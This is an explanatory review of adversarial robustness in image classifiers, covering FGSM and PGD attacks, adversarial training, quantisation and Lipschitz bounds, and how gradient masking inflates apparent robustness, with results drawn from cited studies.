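# Lipschitz regularisation and low-precision training for adversarial robustness in neural networks

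## Background: perturbations, rounding and the Lipschitz constant

A neural network image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Such networks are very accurate on ordinary photographs, but for almost any photograph that a standard network classifies correctly, someone with access to the network can find a change too slight to see that makes the answer wrong. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

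In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". They made barely visible changes to randomly chosen photographs that caused AlexNet, an influential early image network, to label them all "ostrich". They also showed that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of small classifiers to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly.

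How far such a change travels through a network depends partly on the precision of the network's numbers and on how much each layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. Engineers routinely reduce precision to save memory, time and energy. As a defence, researchers have proposed combining coarse rounding with a limit on how much layers can enlarge differences, often with training on adversarial examples added.

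### The attack, and training against it

A claim of robustness means little without a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it is measured with a norm, which gives the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the summed squares. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value at once, each by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

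The two norms permit different attacks. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. That exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but an attacker with that budget could still shift a single value by half the brightness range.

The simplest gradient attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network means lowering a loss L, a number that is large when the answer is wrong. The gradient of L with respect to the input gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full budget in that direction, once:

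x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. This crude step works because small changes to many inputs add up. In a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. The effect grows with n, while the perturbation's ℓ∞ size stays at ε. On MNIST, one step with ε = 0.25 gave an undefended network an error rate of 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a large photograph classifier's answer with a step equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, so storing images in 8 bits does not prevent the attack.

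Their conclusion that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions has not held up well. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Many small changes still add up within any one layer, but if the function bends along the way, a single straight step will often miss the worst point within the budget.

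Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step length α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually begins at a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From these experiments they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture does not cover attacks that search in other ways.

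The same work gave adversarial training, which is training on perturbed inputs generated against the network as it learns, its usual form as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images that the attack finds. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. With seven PGD steps, as on CIFAR-10 here, each training step needs about eight forward-backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

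The results of adversarial training depend on the inner attack and the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned only to predict one class for every input. For their wide CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was as follows.

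| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and computes gradients on the network directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network, hoping it also fools the target. The same network scores 45.8% or 86.0% depending on which of the two attacks is used, so a robustness figure means little unless the attack is also reported.

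Robust accuracy here means the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst-case attack within that budget, since a stronger attack might cause more errors. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training gives no guarantee of robustness, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum and training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

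### Rounding, simulated and real

Quantisation means rounding numbers to a small set of values that a few bits can encode. The version that matters most for this subject acts on activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Many networks clip activations to the range from 0 to 6, a function known as ReLU6. A uniform quantiser with b bits then places 2ᵇ evenly spaced values on that range:

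Q(a) = Δ · round(a / Δ), with step size Δ = 6 / (2ᵇ − 1)

The step is about 0.024 at 8 bits, 0.4 at 4 bits and 2 at 2 bits. With a single bit, every activation becomes either 0 or 6. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step.

For weights, which can be negative, a common choice is a symmetric range from −c to c, where c is the largest magnitude present and the step is c / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1). The formula is nearly the same, but rounding weights and rounding activations affect an attack differently. Werounding happens once, before the network receives any image, and produces a slightly different network through which a perturbation still passes as smoothly as before. Activation rounding happens anew for each input and, unlike weight rounding, can erase a perturbation by giving the clean and perturbed images the same value at some point inside the network.

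Post-training quantisation rounds a network after it has been trained, with little or no further training. Quantisation-aware training instead includes the rounding in the forward pass during training, so that the weights adapt to it. But a rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and no gradient passes back through it to earlier layers.

The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which rounds in the forward pass and treats the rounding as the identity, with derivative 1, in the backward pass. At 4 bits, an activation of 2.3 becomes 2.4, but the gradient passes back unchanged. This takes one line of code, which *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) gives as x + stop_gradient[Quantize(x) − x], where stop_gradient keeps the value of the bracketed term but treats its derivative as zero.

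The name "straight-through estimator" goes back to Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, who used it for neurons that switch on or off at random and presented the rule as a heuristic. Usage has since shifted, and *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) separates the plain identity rule from an estimator derived from a probabilistic model of such random neurons. In work on quantisation, the term usually means the plain rule. This rule does not give the true gradient of the rounded network, which matters both for training and for attacks that rely on gradients.

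Quantisation-aware training also keeps a full-precision copy of the weights. If allowed weights are 0.01 apart and a typical update is 0.0001, rounding would erase each update applied directly to a rounded weight. The full-precision copy accumulates these updates. If a weight in this copy starts at an allowed value, about fifty updates in the same direction move it halfway to the next one, and the rounded weight changes.

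All of this usually runs on ordinary 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. The software computes a value, rounds it to the coarse grid and stores the result in a wide format, so training gets no faster. "Low-precision training" sometimes refers to this simulation, but this report uses the stricter sense, in which the training arithmetic itself runs in short number formats. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes low-precision training from quantisation-aware training by what gets rounded. Low-precision training reduces precision in both the forward and backward passes, and sometimes in the gradients and the optimiser's internal state, while quantisation-aware training mainly imitates the rounding that the finished network will undergo.

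Bfloat16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits. Each uses some bits for an exponent, which sets the scale, and others for a mantissa, which sets the precision at that scale, so the gap between neighbouring values widens as the values grow. Bfloat16 has 7 mantissa bits, which makes the gap 1/128 between 1 and 2, and 1/32 between 4 and 8. In the FP8 variant with 3 mantissa bits, these gaps are 1/8 and 1/2. That variant is about as coarse as a uniform 4-bit quantiser for activations near 6, but far finer near zero.

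Whether a format runs natively depends on the chip. NVIDIA's processors have supported FP8 arithmetic since the Hopper generation and FP4 since Blackwell. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on a news-classification task in several formats. The model processed 2,945 examples a second in native bfloat16 and 1,263 in 32-bit arithmetic, with practically the same accuracy (93.49% and 93.45%). They simulated FP4, so they could measure its accuracy (89.80%) but not its native speed. Likewise, a robustness paper that simulates 4-bit rounding can show how the rounding affects an attack, but not what native 4-bit training would save.

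### How much a network can amplify a change

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest K for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. It is the worst-case amplification. With K = 3, no change to the input can produce a change in the output more than three times its size.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. Any matrix acts as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. The stretch factors are its singular values, and the largest, called the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, is the layer's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. Convolutions are also linear and have a spectral norm in the same sense. The standard way to estimate it is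 power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and then by its transpose, rescaling each time, until the vector settles into the direction of greatest stretch. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the error after T rounds as proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)ᵀ, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values. The method therefore converges slowly when these two values are close.

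The Lipschitz constant depends on the norm. For a linear layer under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest row sum of absolute weights, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) sets out. A layer with one output that weights each of 3,072 inputs by 1/√3072 has a spectral norm of 1, so it does not amplify perturbations measured in the Euclidean norm. Its ℓ∞ constant is √3072, about 55, so an attack that moves every input by 8/255 can move the output by 1.74. Most defences in this field control spectral norms, even though most attacks have ℓ∞ budgets.

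Layers compose, and their constants multiply. ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1, so for a plain stack of linear layers with ReLUs between them

Lip(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂

Ten layers of spectral norm 1.5 allow amplification by up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 times, while ten layers of norm 0.9 shrink any change to at most 35% of its original size. This product bound needs adjusting for other architectures. A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so its bound is one plus the Lipschitz constant of those layers. The standard attention layer of a transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

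Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for AlexNet and found values between 2.75 and 11 for its eight weight layers. Their product is about 790,000, which would allow an invisible change to the input to overwhelm any signal, but the researchers cautioned that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist. Small bounds do rule out adversarial examples if the network's highest score is far enough ahead of the next.

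The product is usually far larger than the true constant. Each spectral norm measures a layer's maximum stretch, which occurs along a particular direction. The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is mapped, after the activation function, to the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and doubles the second. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but with no activation function between them the two layers together leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

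Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, worked out how large the effect could be. If each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are unrelated from layer to layer, every activation layer reduces the bound by a factor of about π, for a total factor of nearly 100 with five linear layers. Trained layers are not random, and Scaman and Virmaux present this as the best improvement one can hope for. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, even for two layers.

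The bound is also loose because the Lipschitz constant covers every possible pair of inputs, including ones that look nothing like photographs. The network may be much flatter near a given image, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes in arguing for local constants. Lowering the spectral norms therefore lowers an upper bound on how much a perturbation can grow, but the actual growth has to be measured experimentally.

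### The hypothesis

Lin and colleagues reasoned that rounding should remove small perturbations, but the quantised networks they tested were easier to fool than full-precision ones. They attributed this to error amplification, the growth of a perturbation from layer to layer. Suppose an attack shifts an activation by 0.03 where the 4-bit step is 0.4. Unless the activation is close to a rounding threshold, it rounds to the same value as before, which removes the shift. If ten earlier layers have enlarged the shift 58 times, to about 1.7, the rounded activation moves by four or five steps, so rounding leaves the shift almost unchanged.

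On this account, rounding can erase a perturbation only if something else keeps the perturbation small inside the network. Lin and colleagues used an orthogonality penalty for this, a training term that pushes each layer's singular values towards 1. But a network that amplifies less should resist small changes better with or without rounding. To show that rounding itself improves robustness, an experiment has to compare the quantised network with a full-precision one trained under the same penalty.

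## What rounding does to a small perturbation

A 2-bit quantiser on the range from 0 to 6 rounds each number to the nearest of four values, 0, 2, 4 and 6, so its output changes at 1, 3 and 5. Suppose an activation is 2.1 on a clean image and 2.8 on the attacked copy. Both round to 2, so the change of 0.7 disappears. If the activation instead moves from 2.9 to 3.1, it crosses 3 and the rounded value jumps from 2 to 4, so the smaller change of 0.2 grows to 2.

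### The worst case and the average case

Since rounding moves a value by at most half a step, there is a limit to how much it can add. The difference between two rounded values splits into three parts:

Q(a) − Q(b) = (Q(a) − a) + (a − b) + (b − Q(b))

The first and last parts are rounding errors of at most Δ/2 each, so

|Q(a) − Q(b)| ≤ |a − b| + Δ

By the same argument, the rounded difference is at least |a − b| − Δ, so rounding can shrink or enlarge a perturbation by up to one step. For a whole layer of M activations, *Small Width, Low Distortions* (Jacques, 2015) gives a vector bound that allows rounding to add up to √M · Δ to the Euclidean distance. With 16,384 activations at 4 bits, that is about 51, however small the perturbation was.

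This additive bound cannot be turned into a Lipschitz constant. In the 2-bit example, the inputs 3 − t and 3 + t are 2t apart and their rounded values are 2 apart, so rounding amplifies the difference by a factor of 1/t. This factor is 10 for t = 0.1 and 1,000 for t = 0.001, and it grows without limit as t shrinks. A quantiser is a step function, so no finite K satisfies the Lipschitz condition for it. The product of spectral norms therefore bounds the growth of a perturbation between two roundings, but not through a rounding step.

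Few activations lie right beside an edge, so the average case matters too. Suppose a is equally likely to lie anywhere in its cell, and the attack moves it by a distance d smaller than Δ. The chance that an edge lies in between is d/Δ. If one does, the rounded value changes by Δ, and otherwise it does not change at all. Hence

expected change = Δ · (d/Δ) = d

expected squared change = Δ² · (d/Δ) = Δ · d

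Rounding with step Δ doesn't alter the average size of a shift d, but when d is below Δ, it raises the expected square from d² to Δd. With a 4-bit step of 0.4 and a shift of 0.03, 7.5% of activations jump by 0.4 and the rest don't change. The mean change is still 0.03, but the mean square is about 13 times what it was before rounding.

Jacques (2013), in *A Quantized Johnson Lindenstrauss Lemma*, connects this calculation to Buffon's needle, the problem of how often a needle dropped on a floor of parallel boards crosses a joint. The difference between two rounded values, measured in steps, is the number of cell edges between the original values. For a shift shorter than one step, this number is 0 or 1. Squaring doesn't change it, so its mean and mean square are equal.

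These results come from work on compressing data into short codes, where a value's position within its rounding cell is uniformly distributed. *Time for dithering* (Jacques and Cambareri, 2016) adds a random offset, called a dither, to every value before rounding it, and shows that the dither cancels the effect of quantisation on distances in expectation. An ordinary neural network has no dither, so the uniform position is only an assumption for its activations.

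If the assumption holds, rounding does little to defend against a gradient attack, because the attack relies on many small shifts adding up, and they still add up after rounding. Suppose a neuron in the next layer sums 1,000 activations, each of which the attack has raised by 0.03. Without rounding, the neuron's input rises by 30. With 4-bit rounding, about 75 of the activations rise by 0.4 and the others do not change, so the input still rises by about 30.

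For shifts longer than a step, rounding has little effect on the expected squared change. If d is a whole number of steps plus a remainder r, the expected squared change is d² + r(Δ − r), and the second term is at most Δ²/4. For a shift of 1.7 at 4 bits, that term adds about 1%. Under the uniform assumption, rounding therefore increases the Euclidean size of small perturbations by the largest proportion and barely changes the size of large ones.

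### Measurements inside a network

Lin and colleagues found nearly the reverse in 2019. They took 128 test images from CIFAR-10, attacked them with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and recorded the activations after the first convolutional block. To compare the clean activations A with the attacked ones A′, they used the normalised distance

D(A, A′) = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

and computed it before and after 3-bit rounding. For small budgets, rounding reduced the distance. Above about 3/255, it increased it. (The text of the paper attributes this measurement to a Wide ResNet, the figure's caption to VGG-16, an older convolutional network.) Rounding also changes ‖A‖₂, so part of either effect may come from the denominator.

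The uniform assumption cannot account for a reduction at small budgets, which means many activations must have been well away from their cell edges. These were most likely zeros, which ReLU produces in large numbers and which lie half a step from the nearest edge. At 3 bits the step is 0.86, so that edge is at 0.43. If an attack raises a zero activation to 0.3, rounding returns it to zero, but if the attack raises it to 0.5, rounding increases it to 0.86. A layer with many zeros would therefore show the pattern that Lin and colleagues measured, with rounding helping up to a threshold and hurting beyond it. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, and they did not test it. If it is right, rounding removes noise only where activations are well away from the edges.

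Rounding the pixels of the input image gives some support for this, because pixel positions are easy to inspect. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) reduced images to a few brightness levels before classifying them. Their attack accounted for the rounding by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of it. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1, an ordinarily trained network had 0% robust accuracy. Rounding every pixel to black or white raised robust accuracy to 75.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points.

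Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or close to white, far from the threshold where rounding switches between them. In the median image, an attacker could push only 47 of the 784 pixels across that threshold. CIFAR-10 pixels don't cluster this way, and with a palette of 300 colours, an attacker could reach about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded versions of the median image. Rounding to eight levels per colour channel raised the robust accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network from 4.2% to 9.1%, under a budget of only 2/255, while clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 83.7%. Retraining on the rounded images raised robust accuracy to 28.1% and clean accuracy to 92.3%. For an adversarially trained network under a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 45.5% without rounding, and the best rounding setting raised it by less than two points.

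Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to two conflicting requirements. Cells must be wide enough that a small perturbation does not cross an edge, yet narrow enough to keep inputs from different classes apart. Only data that already fall into well-separated clusters avoid this conflict. The argument should also apply to hidden layers, where a 1-bit quantiser on the range from 0 to 6 records which side of 3 the activation falls on and little else.

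Lin and colleagues also tracked the perturbation through a quantised VGG-16. The normalised distance between the clean and perturbed inputs to each convolutional layer grew with depth, and it grew more with fewer bits. They blame this error amplification for the weakness of quantised networks.

The perturbation clearly grows with depth in their data, but their account also assumes that it starts out small enough for rounding to remove. That assumption fits poorly with their own threshold, because they ran their main attacks at 8/255, where 3-bit rounding enlarged the distance after the first block. At that budget, rounding can do harm before deeper layers amplify the perturbation. In a quantised network, both the weight matrices and each rounding step can increase the distance, so keeping the layers from stretching a perturbation removes only one cause of the growth.

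### What happens to accuracy

An increase in distance matters only if it changes the network's predictions. Lin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at several activation precisions, without a penalty on its weights, and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. They used the straight-through estimator to obtain gradients through the rounding.

| Activation precision | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Share of clean accuracy kept |
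|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.8% | 39.3% | 41% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 32% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 20% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 15% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 21% |

The effect is clearest at 5 bits, where rounding did not lower this network's accuracy on clean images but lowered its accuracy under attack by nine points. VGG-16 lost about 25 points under attack at the same precision. At 1 and 2 bits, the first network is also less accurate on clean images, so the attack does not explain all of the drop. Lin and colleagues found the same trend when they computed the perturbations on a separately trained VGG-16 and transferred them, so the trend does not depend on gradients taken through the rounding.

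The full-precision network had very little robustness to lose. Under PGD at 8/255, a stricter test than FGSM, it kept only 1% accuracy. Its 39.3% accuracy under FGSM mostly reflects how often a single straight step fails to find an adversarial example. The table shows that plain rounding made a one-step attack succeed more often, but all of these networks, including the full-precision one, were undefended.

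Rounding did much less harm in an adversarially trained network than in the undefended ones, though it still brought no benefit. In a side experiment, Lin and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-18 on PGD examples, one at full precision and one with 2-bit activations. Under white-box PGD the first scored 50.5% and the second 48.9%, a gap of 1.6 points, although the 2-bit version was also 4.5 points worse on clean images. The reduced harm would be expected if adversarial training leaves smaller perturbations inside the network, but this experiment did not measure them. When an orthogonality penalty was used instead, Lin and colleagues report that the loss from rounding became a small gain under FGSM.

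### Rounded weights, and why studies disagree

Rounding the weights moves the boundaries between classes but cannot erase a perturbation. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, studied this effect in a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. They trained it with weights of 1 to 10 bits, attacked it with FGSM at strengths from 0 to 0.5, and averaged the results over five training runs.

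On MNIST, using more bits per weight raised accuracy under very weak attacks but lowered it under stronger ones, where 1-bit weights were the most robust. The effect reversed at an attack budget of about 0.01, which Gorsline and colleagues call the critical attack strength. On a second task, separating two interleaved spirals of points in a plane, it reversed at about 0.125.

This need not contradict Lin and colleagues, whose rounding helped against small perturbations and hurt against large ones, because the two experiments rounded and measured different things. Lin and colleagues' threshold applies to the distance between activations inside one layer. Gorsline and colleagues compared final accuracies. Under a very weak attack, these are close to clean accuracies, which coarse weights tend to lower.

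Their explanation for the benefit at higher strengths is geometric. Precise weights let a network draw tight boundaries around its training data, which helps to separate similar inputs but leaves many of them close to a boundary. Coarse weights force the boundaries further apart. In an idealised model with n inputs and q-bit weights, the mean distance from a data point to the nearest boundary is about

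1 / (2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2))

so every bit removed doubles it. The model assumes that all regions have the same size and shape and that the data fill them evenly. On MNIST, it predicted far less robustness than the network actually showed.

The use of FGSM as the attack is a larger weakness of this evidence. On the spirals, accuracy fell to about 0% as the budget grew and then rose again, which cannot happen under a worst-case attack because a larger budget includes all the smaller perturbations. FGSM was stepping across the other spiral's region and landing back in the correct class. Gorsline and colleagues mention gradient masking as a possible reason why ReLU networks with 1-bit weights did so well. Their critical strength therefore describes accuracy under FGSM, and it might shift or disappear under a stronger attack.

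Published results conflict, as expected with such different set-ups. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed the evidence in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* and found only a handful of studies on quantisation, which reported both harm and benefit from plain rounding. These studies rounded activations, weights or both, and their attacks ranged from a single gradient step to PGD. Gorsline and colleagues found that quantisation stops mattering at the critical strength and that coarse weights do better above it. The review incorrectly describes their finding as quantisation no longer mattering above that strength.

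Language models show the same inconsistency under attacks that change text instead of pixel values. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) compared 12 code-writing models before and after quantisation, using attacks that altered characters, words or sentences in the prompt. On one set of programming problems, the original LLaMA-family models were more robust than their quantised versions in 15 of 18 experiments, but in many other comparisons the quantised model did better. These results provide little evidence about the mechanism, because text edits have no size that can be compared with a rounding step.

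Recent evidence in favour of plain rounding comes from small devices. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes experiments by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks resisted some attacks better than their full-precision counterparts. Those attacks used only the network's confidence scores or final labels, and Costa and colleagues did not adapt them to the quantised hardware. Such an attack can fail because the network is robust or because the signal the attack relies on has been lost. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, tested quantised image classifiers under several kinds of attack and found severe gradient masking and no robust protection, which supports the second explanation.

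## When rounding hides gradients instead of stopping attacks

Gradient masking occurs when gradient attacks fail because the gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist. A masked network scores well in a robustness test, but an attacker who searches in another way can still fool it easily. Rounding alone can cause masking, so a quantised network may score well only because the gradients gave the attack no useful direction.

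### How the gradient disappears

Because rounding is flat between its jumps, an attacker who computes the exact gradient of a network with rounded activations gets zero for every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image, and PGD never leaves its random starting point.

The straight-through estimator avoids this but leaves the other flat parts of the network in place. The tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, has the derivative 1 − tanh²(z), which is 1 at z = 0, about 0.07 at z = 2 and about 0.001 at z = 4. The gradient is a product of the derivatives of all the layers, so a few layers with outputs near −1 or 1 reduce it to almost nothing.

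The output can saturate too. Softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, gives a loss gradient proportional to the probability of the wrong classes. With two classes whose scores differ by 5, that probability is 0.007. Multiplying both scores by four lowers it to about 0.000000002, and a somewhat larger factor makes the computer round it to zero. This scaling doesn't change which class scores higher, so it removes no adversarial examples.

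In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) traced the apparent robustness of quantised networks to vanishing gradients. They rescaled the signal inside the attack without moving the boundaries between classes, and their attacks then succeeded on nearly every image.

### Signs of masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five results that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

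- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- An attack without access to the gradients, such as a transfer attack, succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success, although it could replace the whole image.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

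Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network passes the transfer test, because white-box PGD lowered its accuracy further than transferred PGD did.

These signs can reveal masking, but their absence does not rule it out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some masked networks show none of the five signs.

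### Tanh quantisation

In 2018 Rakin and colleagues proposed adversarial training with tanh-based activation quantisation as a defence. Lin and colleagues replicated it in the experiment with PGD-trained ResNet-18 networks described above, where the other 2-bit network used ReLU6. For the transfer attack, they computed PGD perturbations on a separately trained VGG-16.

| Network | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
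|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |

Tanh quantisation raised accuracy under white-box PGD by 20 points. The transferred attack did more damage than the white-box attack even though it did not use the network's weights, so the 71.0% white-box accuracy overstates the network's robustness. In the ReLU6 network at the same precision, the white-box attack did more damage, as is normal, so Lin and colleagues attribute most of the masking to tanh. ReLU6 is also flat below 0 and above 6, but its derivative is exactly 1 between those limits.

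The replication does not show how robust the tanh network is. Its 61.6% is only an upper bound, from an attack that left the full-precision network at 65.6%, well above that network's white-box score. A white-box attack that got around the saturation might push the tanh network below 50.5%, but Lin and colleagues did not try one.

Adversarial training can also produce masking without tanh. Lin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on FGSM examples, and it scored 94.2% under white-box FGSM at 8/255 but 51.7% under transfer. Adding a random step before FGSM during training restored the normal order, with 51.7% white-box and 87.4% under transfer. (The paper prints 51.65% for both networks, which may be a copying error.)

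### The early claim for binarised networks

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, proposed robustness as a further benefit of networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Their MNIST results contain strong evidence of gradient masking. The table gives accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, for networks with 256 filters in the first layer. For the transfer attack, they trained a small full-precision network to imitate the target's outputs and computed the perturbations on that network.

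| Network | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary, with a learned scale | 16% | 54% |

The learned scale is a small number that multiplies the activations in the hidden layers. Adding it leaves the network binary but removes the entire white-box advantage. Galloway and colleagues traced that advantage to class scores large enough to saturate the softmax. In a smaller version of the plain binary network, these scores were about four times as large as in the other two types. The team also suspected that the jagged gradients of binary units cause a second kind of masking, which scaling does not remove.

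Their headline result came from a network that drew the binary weights of one layer at random on every forward pass. They tested it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the scores before the softmax to search for the smallest Euclidean change that makes the network choose a wrong class. After 100 iterations, the random network kept 71% accuracy, while the best full-precision network kept 1.8%. After 1,000 iterations, the random network was down to 38% and the ordinary binary networks to 19%. Accuracy was still falling as the attack ran longer, so the 71% reflects the length of the attack more than the robustness of the network.

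Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explain that such an attack makes slow progress because each step follows the gradient of one random draw, and the next draw has a different gradient. They instead average the gradient over several draws before each step. Against a defence that randomly switches off activations, averaging ten draws per step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

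Athalye and colleagues did not attack the binarised networks. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for such networks, nevertheless describes it as established that the random version's robustness is fake. The evidence is the random version's similarity to the defences they did break, and the fall from 71% to 38%.

Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, was the closest to rounding of the nine defences in their study. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The defence's designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. A transfer attack had already lowered this to 67%.

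Athalye and colleagues attacked the network by keeping the exact encoding in the forward pass and replacing it in the backward pass with a smooth ramp of similar shape. The straight-through estimator is the simplest case of this method, with the identity as the replacement. The attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained network with the encoding to 30%, below the 47% of an adversarially trained network without it. They attribute the lower accuracy to the weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to 0%.

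### Attacks across bit-widths

Bernhard and colleagues separated the effect of rounding activations from that of rounding weights. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at several precisions and attacked each with FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner, SPSA and ZOO. BIM is PGD without the random start. SPSA and ZOO estimate gradients by changing the input and comparing the outputs, instead of taking gradients from the network. FGSM, BIM and SPSA had a budget of 0.03, while Carlini-Wagner and ZOO minimised the Euclidean size of the change.

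| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights only | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% | 19% |
| BIM, 100 steps | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 6% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% | 83% |

Rounding only the weights made almost no difference, as expected if a perturbation still passes smoothly through the network. With 1-bit activations, a hundred steps of BIM were no more effective than a single step of FGSM, while SPSA, which does not use the network's gradients, was far more effective than either. The 66% figure is therefore a result of gradient masking.

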